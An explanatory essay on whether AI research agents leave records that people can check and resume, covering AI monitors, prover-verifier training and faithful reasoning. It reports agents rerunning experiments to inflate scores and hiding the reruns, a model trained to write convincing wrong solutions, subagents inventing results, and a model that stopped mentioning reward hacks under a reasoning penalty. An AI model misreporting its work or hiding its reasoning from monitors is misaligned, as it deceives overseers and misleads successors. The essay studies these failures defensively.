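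On Sonnet 4, even the best configuration improved the score on held-out data by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the first step, where the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspected they had asked for these preferences in the wrong way, since they had only had the model choose A or B with a single token. They had not tried letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to the full replies.

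The team understood the method well enough to adapt it to a new setting, find the step that had failed and name two things to try next. The work was less successful as research, because nobody carried out those next steps and the method produced no clear gain. It also provides little evidence about withdrawal, because the team had overseen the agents from the beginning and there was no comparison group working from a poorer record.

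The failure on code had a similar cause. That method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Each method depended on a condition that held where the agents developed it but not elsewhere. A list of such conditions would help a successor, and an AAR could often produce one by testing where its method fails before filing the record.

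### August: a mini-paper for every method

The August study by Chen and colleagues covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried was a complete program that trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate system then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

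Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

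Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven failures that the researchers chose, the best AAR method scored higher than the best human idea. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and each AAR figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

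The agents produced far more methods than anyone could inspect by rerunning them, which is why the study required mini-papers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study with a bolder title, list eight sections:

| Section | What the AAR had to write |
|---|---|
| Title | A descriptive name for the method |
| Abstract | A neutral description and a brief reason to expect it to work, with no claimed result |
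| Motivation | Why the failure occurs and why this method should address it |
| Related work | How the method relates to at least five earlier works |
| Method | The training objective, with its equation, and how it changes the model's behaviour |
| Data | Where the data come from and how the AAR builds each part |
| Experimental setup | The base model and training settings |
| Compliance declarations | Any outside models used, and confirmation that no benchmark data went into training |

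In each round, an AAR read the notes and results so far, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a mini-paper about its first choice. One AI monitor read the code to check whether the method obeyed the study's rules. Another compared the mini-paper with the code, and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or if the mini-paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run, such as a training setting. Any edit to approved code required a new review, and the scoring system refused methods that had not passed.

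The system froze the mini-paper before anyone saw a result and later posted it beside the score, so an AAR could not rewrite its reasons to fit the outcome. This record would be especially useful to people who had come to distrust the AARs, because they could see how often each agent's predictions were right.

The freeze also means that a mini-paper contains nothing the AAR learned from the experiment. When a method failed, its mini-paper still gave the reasons it should have worked, and the AAR didn't have to explain in any section why it hadn't. The deception agents alone tried 163 methods, so this applies to most of the record. The required sections also don't cover the candidates that the AAR ranked lower and never tried. A laboratory could fix much of this by having the AAR add a dated postscript after scoring, separate from the frozen text, on what it now believed and would try next.

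The monitor's standard was whether a reader could reproduce the run, but a successor would need more than that to extend it. It is also unclear how well the mini-papers met this standard. When Chen and colleagues later used an automatic text search to find the size of each method's main training set, they recovered a figure for 1,449 of the 1,601 mini-papers. The search may have missed figures in some of the others. They also warned that the stated size might differ from what the code had loaded, which the comparison with the code was supposed to catch. They report no test of how reliably the monitor detected omissions. A separate check flagged 2.4% of the methods for cheating, none of them among the winning methods that the study reports.

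In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It could design training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The dataset had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public sources. At a minute each, one person could read them all in 40 hours. People could therefore inspect much of this method directly and rely less on the AI's description of it.

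### A human and an AI mini-paper compared

Chen and colleagues print two mini-papers on deception in full, one on the best human idea and one on the best AAR method. In this part of the study, deception meant that a model answered a question correctly when asked plainly but said something false when the user applied pressure, for example by offering a tip. Both mini-papers propose training the model on its own honest answers so that it gives the same answer under pressure.

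The human researcher summarises the goal as "your answer should not depend on the pressure". The AAR calls its method "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", describes it as a "truth-value-gated consistency adapter", and also uses the terms "format-fusion" and "selective-compliance guard". It explains these terms, but a reader has to keep several in mind at once. It also says there are six families of training examples but lists seven items, one of them numbered "4c" although there is no 4a or 4b. The numbering is presumably left over from an earlier version, and a newcomer could not tell what 4a and 4b had been.

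The AAR is clearer in other places. It illustrates the failure with a model that can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia but agrees with a document that says Sydney. It also explains that teaching the model to ignore added text would be a mistake because legitimate formatting instructions are added text too. Its solution is to pair examples that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. The model should affirm the true statement and correct the false one.

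The AAR claims that the pairs force the model to respond to truth, because nothing else separates them. The mini-paper gives enough detail for a reader to question this claim, which is a good sign that people can check the work. The planted statements come from lists of only 50 facts, so a model could perhaps memorise which statements to correct. Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the method also improved results on a deception benchmark that the agents never saw.

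The human mini-paper is more helpful to someone who wants to continue the work. Its writer explains why a common alternative, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, might backfire. The writer marks one choice as a rule of thumb with no guarantee, describes the training settings as starting values to tune, and expects the choice of when to stop training to matter more than any of them. The writer also explains what to do if the training has too little effect or damages the model's other abilities. The AAR gives exact settings for a finished program, though it refers the reader to the code for some of them, including how many examples of each kind to use. It gives much less information about which settings matter.

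Part of the difference comes from the assignment. The human researcher was writing a proposal for somebody else to implement, so they had to anticipate what might go wrong. The AAR was describing code it had already written. Asking AARs to write for a colleague who will take over the project might therefore produce better records than asking them to describe a method. This is only one pair of documents, both of them dense, and nobody measured how quickly or how well readers understood either one. Human researchers could also use AI to help write up their ideas.

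### Methods that grew more complex

The August methods became more complex as the search went on, for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the complexity of every mini-paper from 1 to 100, with a single standard training run at the bottom of the scale and a method with six or more parts interacting over several stages at the top. In April, by contrast, complexity rose at first and then levelled off while scores continued to improve. The two results are hard to compare directly because Wen and colleagues measured complexity from code and pseudocode, and on a different problem.

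More complex methods also scored higher in August, but mainly because both complexity and scores rose during a run. Among methods from the same stage, the relationship weakened or reversed. If the extra parts did little for the score, they made the methods harder to understand for little benefit. Wen and colleagues report that the April agents usually tested which components mattered and removed those that didn't. Requiring this pruning before an AAR files its record would use more computing power but leave people with less to understand.

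The mini-papers also didn't explain which parts of a method matter, which is some of the most valuable information a successor could have. Chen and colleagues had to run new searches to find out why the sycophancy methods worked. When agents could build any data they liked but could use only ordinary training on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one more technique, in which the model learns to match the probabilities that another version of itself gives to each possible next word, raised this to 18.7%. Agents with no restrictions reached 26.4%. The training objective therefore seems to have mattered much more than the data, though each figure comes from a single run. Without AARs, people would have had to run these searches themselves, and each one involved at least 150 methods.

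The August record was easier to read than its size suggests because, for a given failure, the agents usually settled on one kind of method already common in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95% trained it on preferences between answers. A researcher who knew the main technique could skim many of the mini-papers as variations on it, so the earlier estimate of 800 hours to read them all is probably too high for an expert.

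This might not last if laboratories reward originality. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge found sufficiently surprising. The judge rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas. In a later safety audit, one did much better than the ordinary winner and the other did worse. The researchers didn't examine whether these methods were also harder to understand.

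### Agents that resume from notes

The August agents had to resume their own research from written records. Each round was a new session, and an agent's only memory of earlier rounds was a file listing what it had tried and how it had scored. It could also read the other agents' results and code on a shared forum, and a literature survey that four other agents had prepared. Scores still rose steadily, which shows that these records were enough for Claude to continue the research.

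These written records might not be enough for a person to resume the work. The model reading them in each new session had the same weights as the model that wrote them, so it still had any knowledge from training that the writer left out, an advantage a person doesn't have. The agent could also test its understanding immediately by running the code, and it never had to deal with a record left by a system it distrusted.

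The literature survey may be a better model than the mini-papers for records that people will use to resume the work. Each entry was a short guide to reproducing a published method, with the main idea, the important design choices and the steps in order. Entries also had to include when the method would and would not help. This kind of information was missing when the April methods failed on code and on Sonnet 4.

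Chen and colleagues removed some of these resources while the agents worked on sycophancy. Without the forum, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. In runs with no internet access, removing the literature survey lowered the result from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than these differences. One sign of this noise is that agents with the survey but no internet did 6.1 points better than agents with both. That difference is almost as large as the one attributed to the forum, and there is no obvious reason why losing the internet should help.

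None of these tests removed the mini-papers. Chen and colleagues don't report how much time or computing power the agents spent writing them, or how often a rejection delayed a useful experiment. The August study therefore shows that AARs can make progress under a documentation rule, but not how much the rule hinders them. The experience with fixed workflows in April is a reason to suspect that it hinders them somewhat.

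In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes similar runs, in which groups of four to six Claude agents each submitted findings for about 16 hours. The team found that the agents' language always drifted until it was hard to tell what they were doing. The title of one late submission included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". The August agents started afresh every round and had to write in complete sections. Both might limit such drift, but the stray "4c" suggests that the agents did not avoid it altogether.

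A reader of the Arcadia post suggested a test of whether a write-up is complete. The research agent would submit only instructions, a separate agent would implement them, and the score would depend on how well that implementation worked. The research agent could no longer succeed with a vague description and good code. The test would still favour instructions that suit an AI reader, which may fill in gaps that would stop a person.

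The August study tested the reverse case, in which AI agents continued a human's research. In 30 runs, the agents received a human researcher's mini-paper and had to implement it faithfully, fill in whatever it left open and then improve on it. They did about as well as agents in 30 other runs that chose their own direction. This doesn't show that the human ideas were useful, because the agents were free to abandon them. In a related test on jailbreaks, five agents that started from five different human ideas explored a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

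Anthropic presents the August results as evidence for having Claude identify promising methods and people refine them, but no one in the study tried the refining step. A follow-up study could give some researchers an AAR's mini-paper and code from the 30 runs, give others only the code and its score, and compare how well each group reproduces the method and then improves it. Researchers new to the project would be the most informative participants, because they would most resemble the people who might have to take over after a withdrawal. The mini-papers deal with failures that have public benchmarks, so even a good result would not show whether people could resume the harder-to-judge research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

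## Experiments on what checkable answers cost

Neither of Anthropic's studies measured how much the agents lost by having to explain themselves. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had measured a related loss two years earlier on a much simpler task, grade-school mathematics problems. The team trained one OpenAI model with rewards only for correct answers, and another that also had to write solutions a much weaker model could check. The second model solved fewer problems. The team called the difference a legibility tax, a term it credits to an earlier essay by one of its members, Jan Leike.

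### The prover-verifier game

In the game, a "prover" writes a solution and a "verifier" scores how likely it is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The verifier stands in for a person who couldn't solve the problem alone but might be able to follow a good explanation.

The prover is a single model with two roles, which its instructions set. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it should write solutions that end in a wrong answer but that the verifier still accepts. Each round of training goes as follows:

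1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In the first round these come from the prover as it was before the game, and later rounds add solutions from earlier provers in both roles.
2. They train a fresh copy of the verifier to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. They train a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning, giving it one of the two roles at random for each problem.
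4. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

Only this training data carries over between rounds. If a trick fools the verifier in one round, examples of it appear in the next round's data, so the sneaky prover needs a new trick. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find one that worked.

The reward depends on how each solution's score compares with the average for several attempts at the same problem. A solution that scores no better than average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. One that scores above average gains the difference if its answer suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Suppose four attempts in the helpful role score 5, 4, 2 and 1, for an average of 3. If the first is correct, it gains 2, and if the second is wrong, it loses 1. The last two get −1 each, even if both are correct. A correct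 but unconvincing solution therefore lowers the prover's reward, which is probably one source of the tax.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that ranked any solution with the right kind of answer for its role above any solution without one, but training went worse. They suspected the two roles had quickly developed different writing styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without examining the mathematics.

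The theory behind the game requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. The team proved that, for idealised provers, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real models only approximate this ideal, and the team could test the verifier against only a few kinds of attack. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory of such proofs also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, which people do not do.

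Training also went badly when the verifier was too small or too large. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poor training settings might explain both failures. If they don't, a laboratory would have to choose a verifier weaker than its AARs, but not by too much, and such a verifier might become a worse stand-in for people as the AARs improve.

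### What people could check in 45 seconds

The model rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate, but its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer.

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Across 15,983 judgements, the contractors became slower and less accurate as this model's training went on. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that their errors nearly doubled. With checkability training, their accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, they judged the trained model's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had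 learned from human-written derivations, and the trained model solved many more problems.

According to OpenAI, checkability training achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with checkability training and 80% without it. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. The legibility tax, meaning the accuracy lost to checkability training, was then 20 percentage points, or a quarter of the accuracy reached by training for correctness alone.

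Kirchner and colleagues thought this might overstate how much accuracy is lost by making answers checkable. Their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so requiring clear prose may have interfered with its reasoning. They could also have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when.

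The study is also limited as evidence about resuming research. The contractors only had to tell valid solutions from invalid ones, not repair a faulty solution or use what they had learned to solve a related problem. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as what lets a reader verify a solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", but someone extending the work would often want to know that reasoning. Grade-school problems have fairly standard solutions, so readers had little to learn from them. The training also needed a known correct answer to every problem, which conceptual alignment research cannot supply.

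Another drawback is that the method trains a model to deceive. The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but its later ones often had a single flaw in otherwise sound work. In one, a girl is three times as old as a three-year-old, but the solution multiplies three by five to make her 15, and every later step follows correctly from that. In a pilot study with ten people, readers became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, although the team warned that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Because both roles share the same weights, a laboratory that trained an AAR this way would also give it practice at writing convincing errors, which would be awkward if the laboratory later came to distrust it.

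### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and a second rewrite its working for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers and left it unchanged while they used the prover-verifier game to train a translator, which receives the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution. In its faithful role, the translator must reach the same answer as the solver, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

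They used older, smaller models than OpenAI had: Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of the solver's improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% | none |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% | all |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% | 27% |
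| Solver with translator | 56.9% | over 99% |

The tax nearly disappeared, which is not very surprising because the translator was given the solver's final answer and told to end with it. It did so 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly have differed from the solver's. The 35-point gap between the solver and the ordinary game is also a poor estimate of the usual tax. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may have been another main cause of its low score.

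Kim and Lee ran no human study, so the experiment doesn't show whether the translations were easier to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and they printed examples from one problem. In that problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version lists 42 books for the first day and 126 for the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

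The sneaky translator's version of this problem has the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. To tell which version is right, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the missing step. This is easy with library books, but in research the missing step could be the hard one. This is only one example, but it shows that a translation can shorten a solution and keep its answer while losing part of the argument.

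The solver was also wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translator writes up those wrong solutions tidily too. A useful translation would make the mistakes easier to find. Kim and Lee did not test whether their translations did this for people, though their verifier became harder to fool between the first two rounds.

The translator's main advantage for a research record may be that it leaves the original working unchanged. A laboratory could file the working with its translation, and a successor could consult the working wherever the translation seemed to lack detail. Another reason to prefer this arrangement, given by Kirchner and colleagues, is that training a model's working to look clear might teach the model to hide its intentions. The value of the original working depends on whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

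### Readable reasoning in other experiments

Other experiments have measured how much performance models lose when they must meet much weaker standards of readability. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning sometimes switch languages partway through their reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward stopped the mixing, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

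The loss of accuracy can be larger or can disappear, depending on the task. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that forcing a model to answer Chinese prompts only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 5.6 points. The same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in questions from China's university entrance examination. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) also reports that controlling the language a model thinks in lowers its accuracy. Keeping to one language is only a small part of being understandable, so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose by giving a full explanation.

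Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, more directly address what a rewritten explanation loses. They trained four small models to answer questions about when events happened, using different versions of the reasoning behind each answer: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, a summary of under 100 words, an explanation written afterwards, and the output of a simple program that picked out the relevant facts. They also asked 100 people to rate the versions, with each person seeing only one kind.

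People found the raw reasoning hardest to read. They rated it 3.46 out of 5 for how well they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for the summaries. But training on the raw reasoning gave the best results for three of the four models. The program's version was among the easiest for people to follow, but training on it gave some of the weakest results.

One interpretation is that the summaries left out something useful to a learner, such as false starts and checks. But the learners were small language models, and what helps them may have little to do with what helps people. People's ratings of their own understanding also don't show whether they understood. Still, a laboratory shouldn't assume that the version readers like best is the most useful to learn from.

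### Research-level mathematics

Nobody seems to have measured a legibility tax on research-level work by running the same system with and without a requirement to be clear. The nearest evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have not yet published. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems and had about 30 experts referee the 39 resulting solutions. For seven of the problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

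The referees repeatedly found that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the most difficult ones. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. These gaps make a proof slow to check, because the reader has to reconstruct the hardest part. They would be even worse for someone extending the proof, since the hardest step often contains the idea that might work elsewhere.

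For the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness and exposition separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic system that coordinates calls to public models, solved the most problems, nine of ten, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with seven. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, reports that only four of ProofCouncil's submissions received full marks for exposition, so at least five of its nine correct solutions did not. A system can therefore solve problems correctly without explaining its solutions clearly, but these scores don't show that it would have solved fewer problems if it had explained them better.

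### What a clean solution leaves out

Translation is safest when a computer can check that nothing essential has changed. This is possible for formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a model that simplifies finished Lean proofs. The model shortened proofs by 87% on average on a set of competition-style problems, 57% on a harder set and 49% on AI-written proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean can confirm that each shorter proof is still valid, but a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand.

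Turning a formal proof into ordinary prose loses that guarantee. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) translated each step separately and then summarised the result in stages. For proofs of university-level mathematics, the prose captured 86% of the key points. A reader who only wants the general idea may not notice the other 14%, but someone trying to adapt the proof might get stuck, depending on which points are missing.

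Even a perfect translation of the final solution would omit how somebody found it, including the approaches that failed. *DeepSeek-R1* covers this better than most papers because it has a section on unsuccessful attempts. It explains, for instance, that the team gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether one is correct. But *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which tries to reconstruct a project's path from its published paper, could not determine whether these attempts came before or after the team's first successful model. A successor would want to know the order because an idea that failed on an early model might work on a later one.

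The omissions can also mislead people about the result itself. *XScientist* (2026) proposes a record format for AI research agents that keeps failed and repaired experiments as well as successful ones. It argues that a reader who sees only the final success cannot tell whether the agent changed its measure of success partway through or dropped a comparison that had failed.

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such a history is. They first estimated how much ordinary papers omit. Experts had listed 8,921 details needed to reproduce 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. In a separate collection of 24,008 runs by AI agents on research engineering tasks, 90.2% of the cost went to failed runs, which a paper reporting only successes would omit.

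Liu and colleagues gave AI agents either a conventional paper and its code or a fuller record that also contained the reasons for each choice, the failed attempts and the raw results. On 35 questions about failures and rejected alternatives, agents with the fuller record scored 81.4%, and those with the conventional version scored 15.7%. The conventional version contained almost none of the answers, so the result mainly confirms that papers leave failures out.

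The advantage was smaller when agents had to act on the information. When asked to reproduce results from 15 papers, they succeeded on 64.4% of the work with the fuller record and 57.4% with the paper and code, and the gap was widest on the hardest tasks. Even this gap may overstate the fuller record's benefit, because Liu and colleagues compiled the record partly from the benchmark's expert checklists, which also seem to have supplied the grading criteria.

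Their last experiment is the most relevant to resuming research, because the agents had to improve on an existing solution. On each of five tasks, two agents started from the same working code and had up to eight hours. One had a polished paper about the solution, and the other had the fuller record, including failures from earlier runs. The agent with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one task, it adopted a good idea after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes to reach the same idea. On another, the agent with the paper tried an approach that was marked in the record as a dead end, abandoned it, and tried it again more than five hours later.

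The early lead lasted on only three of the tasks. On the other two, the agent with the record kept working through the ideas listed in it, while the agent without it found a better approach on one task and refined a single design on the second. When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with an older, weaker model, the agent with the record won both. They concluded that a record helps most when it contains ideas its reader would not have found alone. They apparently did only one pair of runs for each task and model, so chance may explain some of these results.

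People taking over from more capable AARs might resemble the weaker model, and if so, a history of failures would be especially useful to them. But Liu and colleagues designed their record for software, in a terse style without connecting prose, and a person might struggle with it. A list of earlier attempts could also narrow a strong researcher's thinking, as it seems to have done with the stronger model. A laboratory could guard against this by having some of its people work on a problem for a while before reading what the AARs had tried.

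## Whether AI-written research reports match the work

A record of failed attempts helps a successor only if it is accurate. People who resume an AAR's research may spend months on whatever it recorded as promising and skip whatever it recorded as a dead end. In 2026, two groups gave AI agents open-ended machine-learning research to do and compared what the agents wrote with what they had done. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, the agents left out facts that would have changed a reader's view of their results. In a study led from Princeton University, the agents reported their experiments honestly but drew poor conclusions from them.

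### Omissions in Epoch AI's test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better way of refining a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human paper that the agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

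Neither model came close to SDPO. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment but made training much slower. It achieved 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar running times and excluded gains outside the task.

The agents' write-ups gave a better impression, partly because both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs. A method's score varies slightly by chance from run to run, so an agent that repeats the run often enough and reports only the best score can make a useless method look effective. Suppose the baseline scores 50, a new method has no effect, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will then score about 51.5 on average, which looks like a gain of 1.5 points to a reader who doesn't know about the other nine.

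Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Transcripts show both models had recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye still aren't sure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour.

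Both agents also oversold the novelty of their work. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier methods that their own reasoning showed they had drawn on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, probably had the SDPO paper in its training data. It got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its account did not mention the method, although it had searched the starting code for that name.

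Owen and Bye concluded that the two original write-ups weren't directly untrue, so checking them sentence by sentence might have turned up nothing to correct. But someone resuming the work would waste time adjusting a mechanism that contributes almost nothing, and wouldn't know to read the earlier papers, which might explain when the underlying idea works. The case shows that a record can mislead people without containing a false statement, but it covers only one task and a handful of models, so it can't show how common such omissions are.

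### Honest reports with weak conclusions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run Claude, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

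The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. The authors rejected both papers anyway, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve their story. The agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. For example, the persona agent compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, and the result overturned its paper's main claim. Seven of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results. Both agents did present their work somewhat too favorably in their final reports, citing a lenient AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts and giving too little weight to harsher reviews.

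The problem was how the agents reasoned from the evidence. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then argued that the model's internal workings contained no signal a detector could use. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals is weak evidence that all the others would fail. The persona agent based its conclusions on a small set of traits that seemed hand-picked.

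Conclusions like these would be particularly harmful in a record of failures. Liu and colleagues found that agents benefited from a history that marked some approaches as dead ends, but an AAR might call an approach a dead end after one small test on artificial data. A successor could then abandon an idea that deserved a proper trial. To prevent this, the record has to include the test's size, its data and the smallest effect it could have detected, so that a reader can tell whether the agent ruled the idea out or only failed to make it work.

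The papers were also hard to read. Kirgis and colleagues found the first versions so obscure that they asked the agents to rewrite them, and they still gave the rewritten papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. This was partly because, when AI reviewers repeatedly objected to weaknesses in the research, the agents added qualifications instead of redesigning their experiments. Each qualification may have made a paper more accurate, but together they made it hard to see what the agent had found.

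The final papers were factually accurate partly because the main agents had instructions to double-check the work they delegated to subagents. Subagents invented or misrepresented results on five occasions, and the main agents caught all five.

The difference between the studies is more likely to come from the task than from the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both and behaved differently. In the Princeton study, Kirgis and colleagues used it to repeat the project on tables, and it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result honestly. In Epoch's test it concealed its reruns. Epoch's agents had to beat a score, which repeated runs can raise, while the Princeton agents had to satisfy reviewers who kept asking whether the evidence was sound. Anthropic's AARs were also trying to raise scores, so Epoch's result may be the better guide to them. However, the Princeton study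 included only one Sol run, so the difference in Sol's behavior could be chance.

That study also covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them to present a failed search as a finding.

### Written reasoning as a record

Epoch's researchers read the agents' written reasoning and learned from it that the agents had knowingly inflated their scores. A laboratory could file this reasoning with each report, and it would often be the only explanation of why an AAR dropped an idea. Its value to a successor depends on whether it is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model actually reached its decisions.

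Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) analyses a training run that made a model's written reasoning less faithful. The run penalised reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut that the task's designers didn't intend, such as writing code that recognises the test cases. The penalty also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main findings.

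During training, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased by the same 26% as suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have left about 11 of the original 100 unmentioned, and about 46 of the 126. Unmentioned hacks would therefore have roughly quadrupled, while acknowledged hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

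In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though this compares only two runs.

The same thing could happen to research reports if a laboratory rewards documentation that merely reads well. Suppose a grader prefers reports with a clear argument and few loose ends. An AAR that made ten runs and kept the best could raise its grade by doing more careful research, but leaving the other nine out of the report is much easier. Training would then favour the omissions that graders fail to notice, which is the effect Bowkis and colleagues warned about. Google's run is only indirect evidence for this, because it involved a penalty on reasoning and not a reward for polished reports, but in both cases the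 model can improve its reward by changing what it admits without changing what it does.

A laboratory could reward disclosure instead. An automatic check might count the training runs in the logs and mark the report down if it gives a different number. An agent that did ten runs would lose marks for reporting only one, but not for reporting all ten. The laboratory would have to score the research separately, so that an agent could report a failure without lowering its grade for honesty. It would also have to keep the logs where the agent couldn't alter them.

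This approach works for reports but is riskier for reasoning. Google's result supports Kirchner and colleagues' concern that training a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. A laboratory would therefore do better to reward only the separate report.

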